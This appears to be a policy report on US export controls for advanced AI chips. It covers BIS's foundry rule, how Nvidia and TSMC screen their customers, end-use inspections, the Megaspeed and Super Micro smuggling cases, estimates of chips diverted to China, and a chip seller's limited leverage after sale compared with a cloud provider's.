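Suppose that a company in Manila designs a chip to process images from car cameras and orders it from TSMC on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC must presume that it is an AI chip. The designer isn't on the approved list, and the Philippines isn't among the places whose designers can be authorized. But at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip's 90-square-millimetre die has only 9 billion transistors. An approved OSAT in Taiwan will package each die on its own and attests to the transistor count. The presumption then no longer applies, and TSMC can ship without a licence as long as it has seen no red flags.

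Now suppose that a newly registered company in Singapore, with no earlier products, orders a 280-square-millimetre die on the same process and describes it as a video chip. It wants TSMC to send the bare dies to a small packaging company that is not on the approved list. The designer has neither status, TSMC is not doing the packaging, and no approved OSAT can vouch for the finished chip. A single die comes to 28 billion transistors, but nobody BIS trusts can say how many dies will go into each package. The presumption still applies, so TSMC must treat the dies as controlled AI chips.

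The customer might then move the work to an approved OSAT, which would package the dies one at a time and truthfully report 28 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 version of the rule, that would have overcome the presumption, although a new company with a die so close to the limit should have prompted more questions. BIS has since made this harder for designers in Singapore.

### Doubt after May 2025 and a stricter rule in November 2026

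For a year and a half, it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. The rule's presumption determines how a chip is classified, but a different provision determines whether a chip in that class needs a licence for a particular country. In January 2025, the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published one day before the foundry rule. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry might have to presume that a die was a controlled AI chip and still conclude that it needed no licence to send the die to Singapore. Shipments to China needed a licence with or without the AI Diffusion Rule.

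According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear in this period which parts of the Diffusion Rule remained valid. In his letter, Moolenaar complained that the May announcement had left it ambiguous whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to non-approved designers outside China without the checks in the foundry rule. The announcement concerned the Diffusion Rule, though Tom's Hardware, which reported the letter, took it to mean that the administration had declined to enforce the foundry rule. BIS evidently considered the foundry rule still in effect in April 2026, when it amended the deadline for designers.

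Under the interim final rule of November 2026, foundries and chip packaging and testing companies (OSATs) need a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to the Korean-language *US Chip Export Curbs Also Weigh on Samsung and TSMC* (Lee Jin-kyung, 2026). The rule also requires chip exporters, including foreign foundries, to investigate their customers and those customers' owners.

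BIS also reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a licence. Besides China, these places now include Singapore and four other countries that the rule singles out for their diversion risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the same limits can apply if the designer's ultimate parent is in one of these places. A Chinese group therefore gains nothing by ordering through a subsidiary in a country with looser rules if the foundry finds out who owns the subsidiary.

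The main target seems to have been attestations by outside packaging companies. The Korean-language *Samsung and TSMC Halt Some Advanced Chip Shipments to China* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) explains that some Chinese designers had been getting chips without a licence after an independent packaging or testing company confirmed that the chips were not controlled. Those attestations may well have been accurate, but a transistor count doesn't show who is behind an order, and BIS wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries that have their advanced chips made elsewhere.

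Within days, Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would stop shipping some chips while they applied for licences, the Financial Times reported on 19 November. TSMC paused Chinese orders covered by the rule at 16 nanometres and below, according to a Reuters report that Park cites. The Financial Times named Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers in China. Nobody has confirmed how many shipments stopped. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held back chips for some designers outside China while it checked its compliance.

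### What a foundry can see and what it cannot

A foundry is in some ways better placed to enforce export rules than Nvidia is. TSMC reported 522 customers in 2024, few enough to investigate one by one. An advanced chip takes months of joint engineering before production starts, so TSMC's staff have time to learn about a customer and notice if its claims don't match what they see. A foundry's refusal is also harder to get around. A buyer refused by Nvidia may find the same accelerator through a reseller, but a company whose new design is refused by a foundry can't buy that chip from a reseller, because it hasn't been made yet.

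The customer also cannot hide some facts about the chip from the foundry, such as its area, the process and the number of wafers. Heim argued to Reuters that Sophgo's design was recognisably for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for a Chinese company, given the risk that it would end up with Huawei. TSMC had made the first Ascend 910 for Huawei before September 2020, so its engineers may have been able to compare Sophgo's design with that chip. It is unclear how similar the two designs were or whether TSMC's contracts allowed such a comparison.

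TSMC's defence, as it told investors in its annual report for 2024, is that its place in the supply chain inherently limits what it can know about who ends up using its chips and for what. This is true of a die that goes to a packaging company and then to the designer's customers. A foundry cannot inspect a data centre it doesn't know about, and it has no connection to a bare die that would let it trace the die or switch it off.

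But the argument covers less than it seems to. In the Sophgo case, much of the useful evidence was available before shipment: the customer was Chinese, the process was advanced, and Heim thought the design was clearly meant for AI. BIS built its rule around this kind of evidence. A foundry or packaging company can answer most of the rule's questions while it still has the chips, and the rule does not require TSMC to track dies around the world.

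A package with few enough transistors is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, even if the customer has lied about everything else. Designer status, however, depends on identity, so a front company in an allied country could qualify as authorized if it hid its real client well enough. The vetting form may catch the front company, but the foundry fills it in largely with information from the designer and public records. This is a good reason for BIS to replace authorization with approval, which involves government agencies that may have intelligence the foundry lacks.

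Letting a foundry attest to its own customers' chips also creates a conflict of interest. TSMC and Samsung are both on BIS's list of 24 approved OSATs as well, and each earns money from the orders it clears. BIS relies on a foundry that does its own packaging knowing for certain what is in the package. Such a foundry can't plead ignorance, but it still has a financial incentive to clear orders, so the possibility of a heavy fine has to deter it from attesting falsely.

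### The cost of suspecting everyone

The rule burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, sent BIS comments and questions on its provisions in March 2025 (SIA 2025). BIS had estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year, each taking 29.4 minutes to complete by its standard figure. That adds up to only about 184 hours a year for the whole industry, but it almost certainly excludes the time companies spend investigating customers or waiting for an answer. BIS also made the estimate before it narrowed the routes in November 2026.

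Delay is probably the greater burden. An industry source told the Financial Times that the government would probably license consumer smartphone chips, but that the wait could still disrupt production considerably. Phone makers plan their launches around the delivery of a particular processor, so a licence that arrives three months late may be of little use. Faisal reports that the new rule also affects chips for cars. The Korean-language *US Closes AI Chip "Fast Track" Through Southeast Asia* (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026) reports that the concern in South Korea extends to Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies.

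In response to complaints about false suspicion, BIS says companies had asked for clearer rules. After the 2022 controls, many wanted more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the performance limits. A presumption with fixed thresholds provides that guidance, so an honest foundry does not have to guess whether its checks were good enough. A foundry can still apply for a licence when the presumption applies. The earlier system, in which foundries relied more on what customers told them, had let through an estimated two to three million dies.

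These replies are convincing for the January 2025 rule, which gave an honest designer several ways to show that its chips didn't need a licence, but less so for Chinese phone chips after November 2026. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi says its 2025 XRING O1 processor has 19 billion transistors, far below the limit of 30 billion. BIS itself considered a chip under that limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip if a trusted company packaged it. Requiring a licence for such a chip gives BIS information about the customer but adds little protection against another Ascend.

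Chinese designers that cannot rely on TSMC or Samsung also have more reason to order from SMIC, China's largest foundry, over which BIS has much less influence. BIS could limit this effect and avoid much of the delay by issuing a single licence for all shipments of a phone processor once its engineers have examined the design.

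## Screening resellers and buyers, and inspecting after delivery

TSMC can hold back a suspicious die while it is still in the factory. Nvidia can't hold back a finished accelerator once it has shipped, so it depends on other companies to be careful. Nvidia investigates its direct customers, which include server makers, distributors and large cloud companies. Server makers investigate the companies that order their machines, and distributors investigate their resellers.

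By the third or fourth sale, Nvidia is relying on another company's screening of the buyer. That company stood to earn money from the sale and may have used documents the buyer wrote.

### Contracts, resale limits and "no sell" lists

A supplier can use its contracts to gain some control over buyers beyond its direct customers. It can forbid resale to restricted parties, ask for the end user's name and the data centre's address, reserve a right to inspect, and require its customer to impose the same terms on the next buyer. Nvidia does not appear to publish its agreements with server makers and distributors, so outsiders cannot tell which of these terms it uses or how often it enforces them.

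Such terms bind only the companies that agree to them. Suppose a distributor has promised Nvidia to pass the terms on to its customers, and one of those customers, an operator in Johor, resells 200 servers to a broker. Nvidia can complain to the distributor and stop supplying it, and the distributor may be able to sue the operator. But neither Nvidia nor the distributor has a contract with the broker that now holds the servers.

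A supplier that bans resale without its consent mostly learns about honest buyers, because they are the ones who ask. Distributors also commonly tell their suppliers what they have sold and to whom, but the customer named in the report may be another reseller.

Nvidia also keeps a "no sell" list of companies it refuses to supply. It can add a company on suspicion alone, much faster than BIS can add one to the Entity List. But unlike the Entity List, which is public and binds every exporter, Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia shares the list with server makers and distributors or requires them to follow it. If it does neither, a company on the list may still be able to buy Nvidia's chips from somebody else.

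BIS sometimes punishes a supplier for what happens to goods further down the supply chain. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that BIS had fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for not stopping goods from reaching companies on the Entity List through transfers within one country. The fine gives other suppliers a reason to ask where their goods will go next.

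### How BIS inspects goods after delivery

An end-use check is an inspection, before or after shipment, to see whether goods are where they should be and used as declared. BIS calls one done after shipment a post-shipment verification. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS specialists search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to check whether it still has the goods and what it is doing with them.

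The specialist recommends a rating based on the officer's findings, and a supervisor reviews it. A "favorable" rating means the buyer is following the rules, and an "unfavorable" one means there are signs of a violation. The rating is "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for example, because the buyer refused access or the goods could not be found. After an unfavorable or unverified result, the specialist is supposed to take further steps, such as putting the company on a watch list or referring the case to investigators.

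BIS has no police powers abroad, so it needs the host government's cooperation. In China, its officers arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on its public Unverified List if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, and to move the company to the Entity List if the government blocks the check for another 60 days. A more willing government can help a great deal, because its officers can enter premises and question people under local law.

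BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 of them before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Export control officers based at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the total, or roughly 1,620. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025):

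1,620 ÷ 12 = 135 checks per officer in a year

That is more than two checks a week for an officer who may have to cover several countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* counted only nine foreign locations with an export control officer. The checks cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, and BIS does not appear to publish a separate figure for AI chips.

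The number of officers has since grown, although the published figures may not count the same people. At a hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said only 11 export control officers were conducting checks overseas, according to New Kerala (2026). In July, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, put the number of "enforcement officials" abroad at 25. He asked Congress for money to raise that to 65 and to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. He said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

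Employees of the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, do some of the checks. Their main job is to help American companies sell in a country, so they have some reason not to upset buyers there. In a report on firearms, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had no guidance on how these employees should separate duties that might conflict.

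BIS has also neglected some of the checks it planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024. BIS selected 642 shipments out of about 9.35 million exports, or roughly one in 14,600. Most of those exports were probably ordinary goods with little reason for inspection, so the ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is. However, BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications open in its system, and in 23 of those cases nobody had made the visit. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

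Because specialists had not closed these cases, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list or opened preliminary investigations in five. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, since the case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and then added the missing parties to the list, opened investigations or did both. The audit was not specifically about AI chips, but it shows that hiring more officers will not be enough if nobody in Washington acts on their findings.

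### What a visit can prove

An inspector in a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the servers with those in the shipping records, check whether the servers are running, and ask for the lease and the electricity bills. If everything matches, that is good evidence that the buyer had those servers that day, but the buyer could still move them the next week. If the inspector checks only 50 of 2,000 servers, the other 1,950 may be missing, although choosing the 50 at random makes it much harder to hide that many servers are gone.

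A visit reveals very little about who is using the chips. A server in Malaysia looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. To identify the user, an inspector would need the operator's customer accounts, contracts and payment records, and even these may name a front company. This limitation has mattered more since the rule of 19 November 2026, under which an operator can break the law without moving any chips.

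Warehouses are especially difficult to inspect because a boxed server uses no electricity and has no customers, so the inspector can check little besides the box, its label and its contents. Buyers can have honest reasons to store servers, such as a delay in finishing a data centre. But AI chips lose value quickly as new generations appear, so a buyer that stores thousands of them for months should expect to be asked why.

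Nvidia also visits sites itself. Its engineers can recognise a genuine machine more easily than a government officer who also inspects other goods, such as machine tools, and Nvidia can send more people if it wants to. But it can enter a site only with the owner's permission or under a contract, and it has an interest in finding nothing wrong. Its Fleet Intelligence software can report on chips between visits.

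### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia made it an Nvidia Cloud Partner four days after its ownership changed, according to Thairath, a Thai news outlet retelling a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary nevertheless soon acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to trade records obtained for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. That is about 350 times the cash Megaspeed held at the end of 2023. The gap is a reason to ask where the money came from, though it does not prove wrongdoing, since a young company can pay for chips with loans or its clients' money.

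Most of the chips reached Megaspeed through the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying technology to China's military. A chipmaker's control weakens when its chips pass through a reseller like this. If Nvidia sold the chips to that branch inside the United States, its own sale was not an export, and the branch would have been responsible for checking Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and that its imports raised questions because they did not match its declared data-centre capacity.

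The official account of what followed comes from a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on 16 November:

- In 2024, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
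- Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

The two departments did not say what the inspection found. They promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have charged Megaspeed or any of its executives. Singapore has confirmed that it is examining whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, but has not said which laws.

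Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records. The timing suggests that the government's interest prompted the decision, although Nvidia may have had its own suspicions.

Nvidia's public statements after June 2025 are hard to reconcile with the listing. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Crypto News Navigator, also summarising Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand then-new Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the remaining chips were in those warehouses.

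According to the same account, another batch of Blackwell chips had arrived the month before, apparently in November 2025. If so, the "no sell" list had not cut off Megaspeed's supply five months after Nvidia decided not to sell to it. Another company may have sold the chips, or the order may have been an old one.

The data-centre owner had more direct control. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders in February 2026 that it had ended Megaspeed's contract at a site in Malaysia and given 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider, according to Yahoo Finance's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. A data-centre owner can evict a tenant, but it doesn't control where the tenant's servers go. Any servers Megaspeed had installed at the site would have had to be moved, sold or handed over, and Nvidia could not have learned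 from its 2025 visits where they went.

Huang answered questions about Megaspeed in Congress twice in the first week of December 2026, first for more than 11 hours behind closed doors in the House and then at the public Senate hearing. Mollman and Feldman report that he told the Senate committee's chairman he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He was speaking about smuggling in general, and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

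What Nvidia had been told by then is disputed. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to the company. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports divisions inside the administration over the affair.

According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Huang had an undisclosed personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship was a possible conflict of interest because employees may find it harder to turn down a customer connected to their chief executive. Huang testified that he never gave the executive confidential information. There is no public evidence that the relationship changed any decision about Megaspeed's orders.

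The public record shows that Megaspeed obtained a very large number of chips, that the government began investigating it in 2024, and that Nvidia cut it off in June 2025. It has not been proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China or, if it did, that anyone at Nvidia knew. The New York Times also found that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. This is a separate question from smuggling, because Megaspeed could have kept every chip in the right building and still worked mainly for Chinese clients. Such remote service was not necessarily illegal at the time.

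### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. BIS describes the case as the largest ever for semiconductor smuggling. The government has not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

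The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, Company-1 claimed to be the end user and, with the defendants, produced false documents to get the orders through Super Micro's internal approval. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

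In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1's stock and recorded 2,107 servers. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the auditors were looking at non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), citing the indictment, adds that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

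A little arithmetic would have given the auditors a reason to doubt what they saw. If these were eight-chip servers that needed about as much power as Nvidia's H100 model, running them all would have taken:

2,107 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 21.5 megawatts

A company that has spent this much on servers should be able to name the data centre that will supply the power and say when it will be ready. BIS had recommended this check three months earlier. It is not publicly known whether the auditors asked.

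Commerce Department officers came to inspect Company-1's purchases in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker moved serial-number labels onto some of the same replicas the day before, and that surveillance cameras recorded the work. They also say that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but has not said whether it deceived the officers. They may already have been suspicious, since the charges followed three months later.

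If the allegations are true, Super Micro's approval of orders before sale and its audit afterwards both failed. In both cases, compliance staff accepted evidence that the buyer had prepared with help from people inside Super Micro. Liaw was responsible for developing new business and sat on the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and a compliance department is poorly placed to catch someone that senior.

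The indictment also quotes messages that prosecutors will presumably use to show that Liaw knew the risk. In one, an executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was "very concerned", according to Fortune (2026). Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large and, according to prosecutors, lives in Taiwan. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). EconoTimes dates his plea agreement, which covers four counts, to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask him to. He will be sentenced on 8 September 2027. His plea makes the account of the scheme more credible, but it does not prove the case against Liaw.

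Nvidia responded to the charges by saying that it gives no service or support to diverted systems and that the enforcement mechanisms are "rigorous and effective", according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. That overstates their effectiveness if prosecutors are right that half a billion dollars' worth of servers reached China in about three weeks.

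### Other prosecutions

The Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases, including Super Micro's. Some of them have pleaded guilty and courts have entered some judgments, but in one case the court excluded key evidence.

The other American cases are smaller, and each involves a different check:

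- **Tampa.** Prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor posed as the buyer of chips bound for China, although it had never completed a property deal. The Justice Department said in November 2025 that the defendants had exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An estate agent ordering AI chips is a textbook red flag, and a seller who looked into the company's business should have noticed it.
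- **Houston.** Prosecutors allege that a warehouse in the United States removed Nvidia's markings and labelled the goods with an invented brand. The Justice Department put the value of the chips in this case at $160 million or more in December 2025. False labels are aimed mainly at customs officers and freight companies, which have to rely largely on labels and paperwork.
- **Los Angeles.** Exporters declared Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Chips bound for either country did not need a licence at the time, so the paperwork seemed to be in order when the shipments left. Most such shipments have needed one since November 2026.

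Taiwan has also begun to prosecute. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips. The case matters mainly because Taiwanese prosecutors can reach suspects and warehouses that BIS cannot.

These cases are a biased sample of smuggling because they include only people who got caught. They suggest that a single check is seldom enough. A warehouse visit would have missed a false destination on a customs form, just as a search of company records would have missed a replica server.

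### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The best-known estimate, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers worked from press reports and other public evidence, and had to assume how much smuggling that evidence misses. The wide range reflects those assumptions, so the median should not be treated as a measurement.

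The Financial Times took a narrower approach in July 2025. It examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people with knowledge of the deals, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. This approach provides better evidence about particular deals, but little about those the reporters did not find.

Court cases also give a minimum. Prosecutors do not say how many chips were in the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, but assuming a price of $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server gives a rough idea:

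$510 million ÷ $500,000 × 8 ≈ 8,200 chips

$510 million ÷ $300,000 × 8 = 13,600 chips

One alleged scheme would then have moved between 6 and 10 per cent of the think tank's median estimate for the whole of 2024 in about three weeks. If the allegations are true, an annual total in the low tens of thousands looks too small for 2025, but this evidence is not enough to tell whether the total was 100,000 or 500,000.

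According to the Justice Department, the larger figure of $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought, and prosecutors have not said publicly that all of it reached China. People often quote the figure as the value of the smuggled servers, and BIS's annual report describes it as the amount the defendants conspired to export. Alperovitch, who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, likewise spoke of indictments involving billions of dollars in illegally exported chips.

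Investigators can also compare a company's imports with the number of chips its data centres could run, as reporters did with Megaspeed. The gap is an upper limit on what the company could have diverted, because some of the missing chips may be in storage or at an unidentified site. For example, at 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, the 68.4 megawatts that Megaspeed lost in Malaysia could have powered about 54,000 H100s, before allowing for cooling. If a company's imports far exceeded its total capacity, it would need to explain why, and an inspector could begin by asking to see the excess chips.

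All these estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may give those companies just as much computing power.

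## Why a sold chip gives less leverage than a rented one

A cloud company can close a customer's account and cut off its access to rented chips within hours, but a company that has bought the same chips can keep using them after its supplier cuts off contact. The suppliers differ in post-sale leverage, meaning what they can still withhold or impose once the buyer has the goods. Nvidia and AMD mostly sell their chips, so they have much less leverage over users than a cloud company has over its customers.

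### Seller and landlord compared

A cloud provider knows who holds the account, how the customer pays, how many chips it uses and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and the traffic between servers. From these it can often tell a large training run from a service that answers users' questions, because training usually keeps thousands of chips at full load for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while the service is busier at some hours than others. The provider usually cannot see the model or the data, especially if the customer rents whole servers and encrypts its work. So it might notice that a customer was training a large model without knowing whether the customer had tested it for dangerous abilities.

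A seller sees none of this unless the buyer agrees to share it. The seller has the order, the delivery address and perhaps some later support requests.

A cloud provider can cut off a tenant's computing power, storage and network connection, while a chip seller can withhold only what the buyer has not yet received. The provider can also act faster. It can close an account in minutes, although the contract may require notice and a careful provider would want a few days to check its facts. A seller's refusal to deliver has no effect until the next delivery would have arrived, which may be a year away.

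Acting costs each of them money. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a provider that evicts a tenant from 10,000 chips loses this much for every month they stand idle:

10,000 × 730 hours × $2 = $14.6 million

A seller that refuses an order for 10,000 chips gives up $375 million to $625 million, the price of 1,250 eight-chip servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each. But while chips are scarce, another buyer will take the order's place. Even the larger sum is only about 0.6 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the three months to October 2026.

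Nvidia could find it harder and more expensive to turn away doubtful buyers. It told investors that its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026. If demand fell, it would still have to find buyers for a great many chips.

### Ten thousand chips and a breach after one year

Suppose a customer uses 10,000 chips that will last four years, and after one year its supplier discovers that the customer has been breaking the rules.

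10,000 chips × 4 years = 40,000 chip-years in total

10,000 chips × 1 year = 10,000 chip-years already used

30,000 ÷ 40,000 = 75 per cent still to come

A company that rents out chips can withdraw all of that 75 per cent, whereas one that has sold them can only refuse later orders. Refusal has no effect on a customer that never meant to order more.

A chip rental company's advantage over a seller shrinks the longer the breach goes unnoticed. If the rental company finds out after three years, it can withdraw only 25 per cent of the total chip-years. Each month it spends investigating gives the customer another 833 chip-years, or about 2 per cent of the total. Neither the rental company nor the seller can take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere.

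The customer will also look for replacements. It may buy chips on the grey market or rent them from a less careful cloud company. If it replaces half of what it loses, the landlord's action removes only 15,000 chip-years, or 37.5 per cent of the total, while the seller still removes nothing.

The seller does much better against a customer that needs frequent upgrades. Suppose the customer planned to add 10,000 new chips after two years, each twice as fast as the old ones. Over the remaining two years, they would do as much work as 40,000 chip-years on the old chips:

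10,000 × 2 years × 2 = 40,000

The customer's plans now total 80,000 units. A seller that refuses the upgrade removes 40,000 of them, or half, while a company that would have rented both batches to the customer removes 70,000, or 87.5 per cent.

A fast-growing AI developer depends on new chips even more. If it starts with 10,000 chips and doubles its computing power at the start of each following year, it will use 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 units over the four years, or 150,000 in all. Without new deliveries, it would use only 40,000 over the same period. The table shows the share of the four-year total that each supplier can remove by acting after one year.

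| Customer's plans | Landlord | Seller | Landlord, if the customer replaces half its loss | Seller, if the customer replaces half its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further chips | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| One upgrade after two years | 87.5% | 50% | about 44% | 25% |
| Doubling every year | 93% | 73% | 47% | 37% |

A chipmaker's refusal to sell more chips therefore seriously threatens a leading AI developer but not a front company that wants only one batch of servers. The assumption about replacements probably understates the threat to the developer, because 50,000 chips are much harder to find on the grey market than 500.

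Even so, a refusal to sell takes effect slowly. In the upgrade case, the customer loses nothing in the first year after the seller finds out about a violation. A developer that broke a safety rule during a three-month training run could finish the run on chips it already owned. If it were renting the chips, the provider could stop the run halfway.

### Why the law does not give the seller more control

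A patent normally lets its owner forbid others to use or sell an invention, and Nvidia has many patents on its chips. But the owner loses this right over a particular item once it or an authorised seller sells that item. The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark had sold some printer cartridges at a discount on condition that buyers used them once and did not resell them. Impression Products acquired used cartridges, refilled and sold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in those cartridges had ended with the sale, whatever conditions it had attached, and even if it had first sold them abroad.

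A broker that buys used accelerators from a neocloud can resell them without infringing Nvidia's American patents, even if the neocloud had promised Nvidia not to sell them.

The Court left Lexmark free to enforce its conditions under contract law, so Nvidia could sue the neocloud for breaking its promise. But Nvidia has no contract with the broker and could sue the broker only in special circumstances, such as when Nvidia could prove that the broker had knowingly persuaded the neocloud to break the contract.

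Even a successful claim against the neocloud might achieve little. Courts usually award money to cover the seller's loss, and Nvidia has lost very little if the neocloud paid the full price for the chips. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce that sum if it looks like a punishment. A dominant supplier that dictates whom its customers may serve also risks an antitrust complaint.

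Export law still applies after a chip passes to a broker, but only the government can enforce it, so Nvidia cannot use it to recover a server.

Export law does give the seller one source of leverage. The regulations forbid anyone to service an item that they know was exported unlawfully, so Nvidia must refuse a buyer's demand for a warranty repair on such a chip.

### What a chipmaker can still withhold

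After a sale, a chipmaker's strongest leverage is its ability to refuse the next delivery, which works best on customers without alternatives. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, divides Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and leading AI developers. The hyperscalers are building their own chips to replace Nvidia's, so they could withstand a refusal more easily than the second group, which has no competing chips and often needs Nvidia's financial help as well.

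Nvidia has apparently used this dependence to influence whom its customers serve. According to a Financial Times report summarized in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. The limit covers only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

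A spoken limit is hard to prove or enforce, and this one is loose. If a cloud company with 10,000 H100s rented 49 per cent of them to Chinese clients, those clients would have:

4,900 × 15,832 ≈ 77.6 million TPP

That is more than six times the § 744.24 threshold. Still, the report suggests that a seller can influence which tenants a cloud company chooses, as long as the company wants more chips.

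Support and repairs are a weaker source of leverage. Parts fail regularly in a large cluster, and Nvidia's engineers help find faults and keep the machines running at full speed. If 5 per cent of the chips in the worked example failed each year and the customer could not replace them, it would lose about 2,200 chip-years over the three remaining years, or between 5 and 6 per cent of the original total. It would lose more if its staff struggled to run the cluster without help. But it might find an independent repairer or take working parts from broken servers.

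A chipmaker gains even less leverage by withholding new drivers and firmware. A driver is software that lets a computer use the chip, and firmware is software stored in the hardware. The versions that came with the chip keep working. A customer without updates misses security fixes and speed improvements and may eventually be unable to run new AI software, but this could take years. Nvidia also offers many of its drivers for public download, so it would struggle to keep them from one customer.

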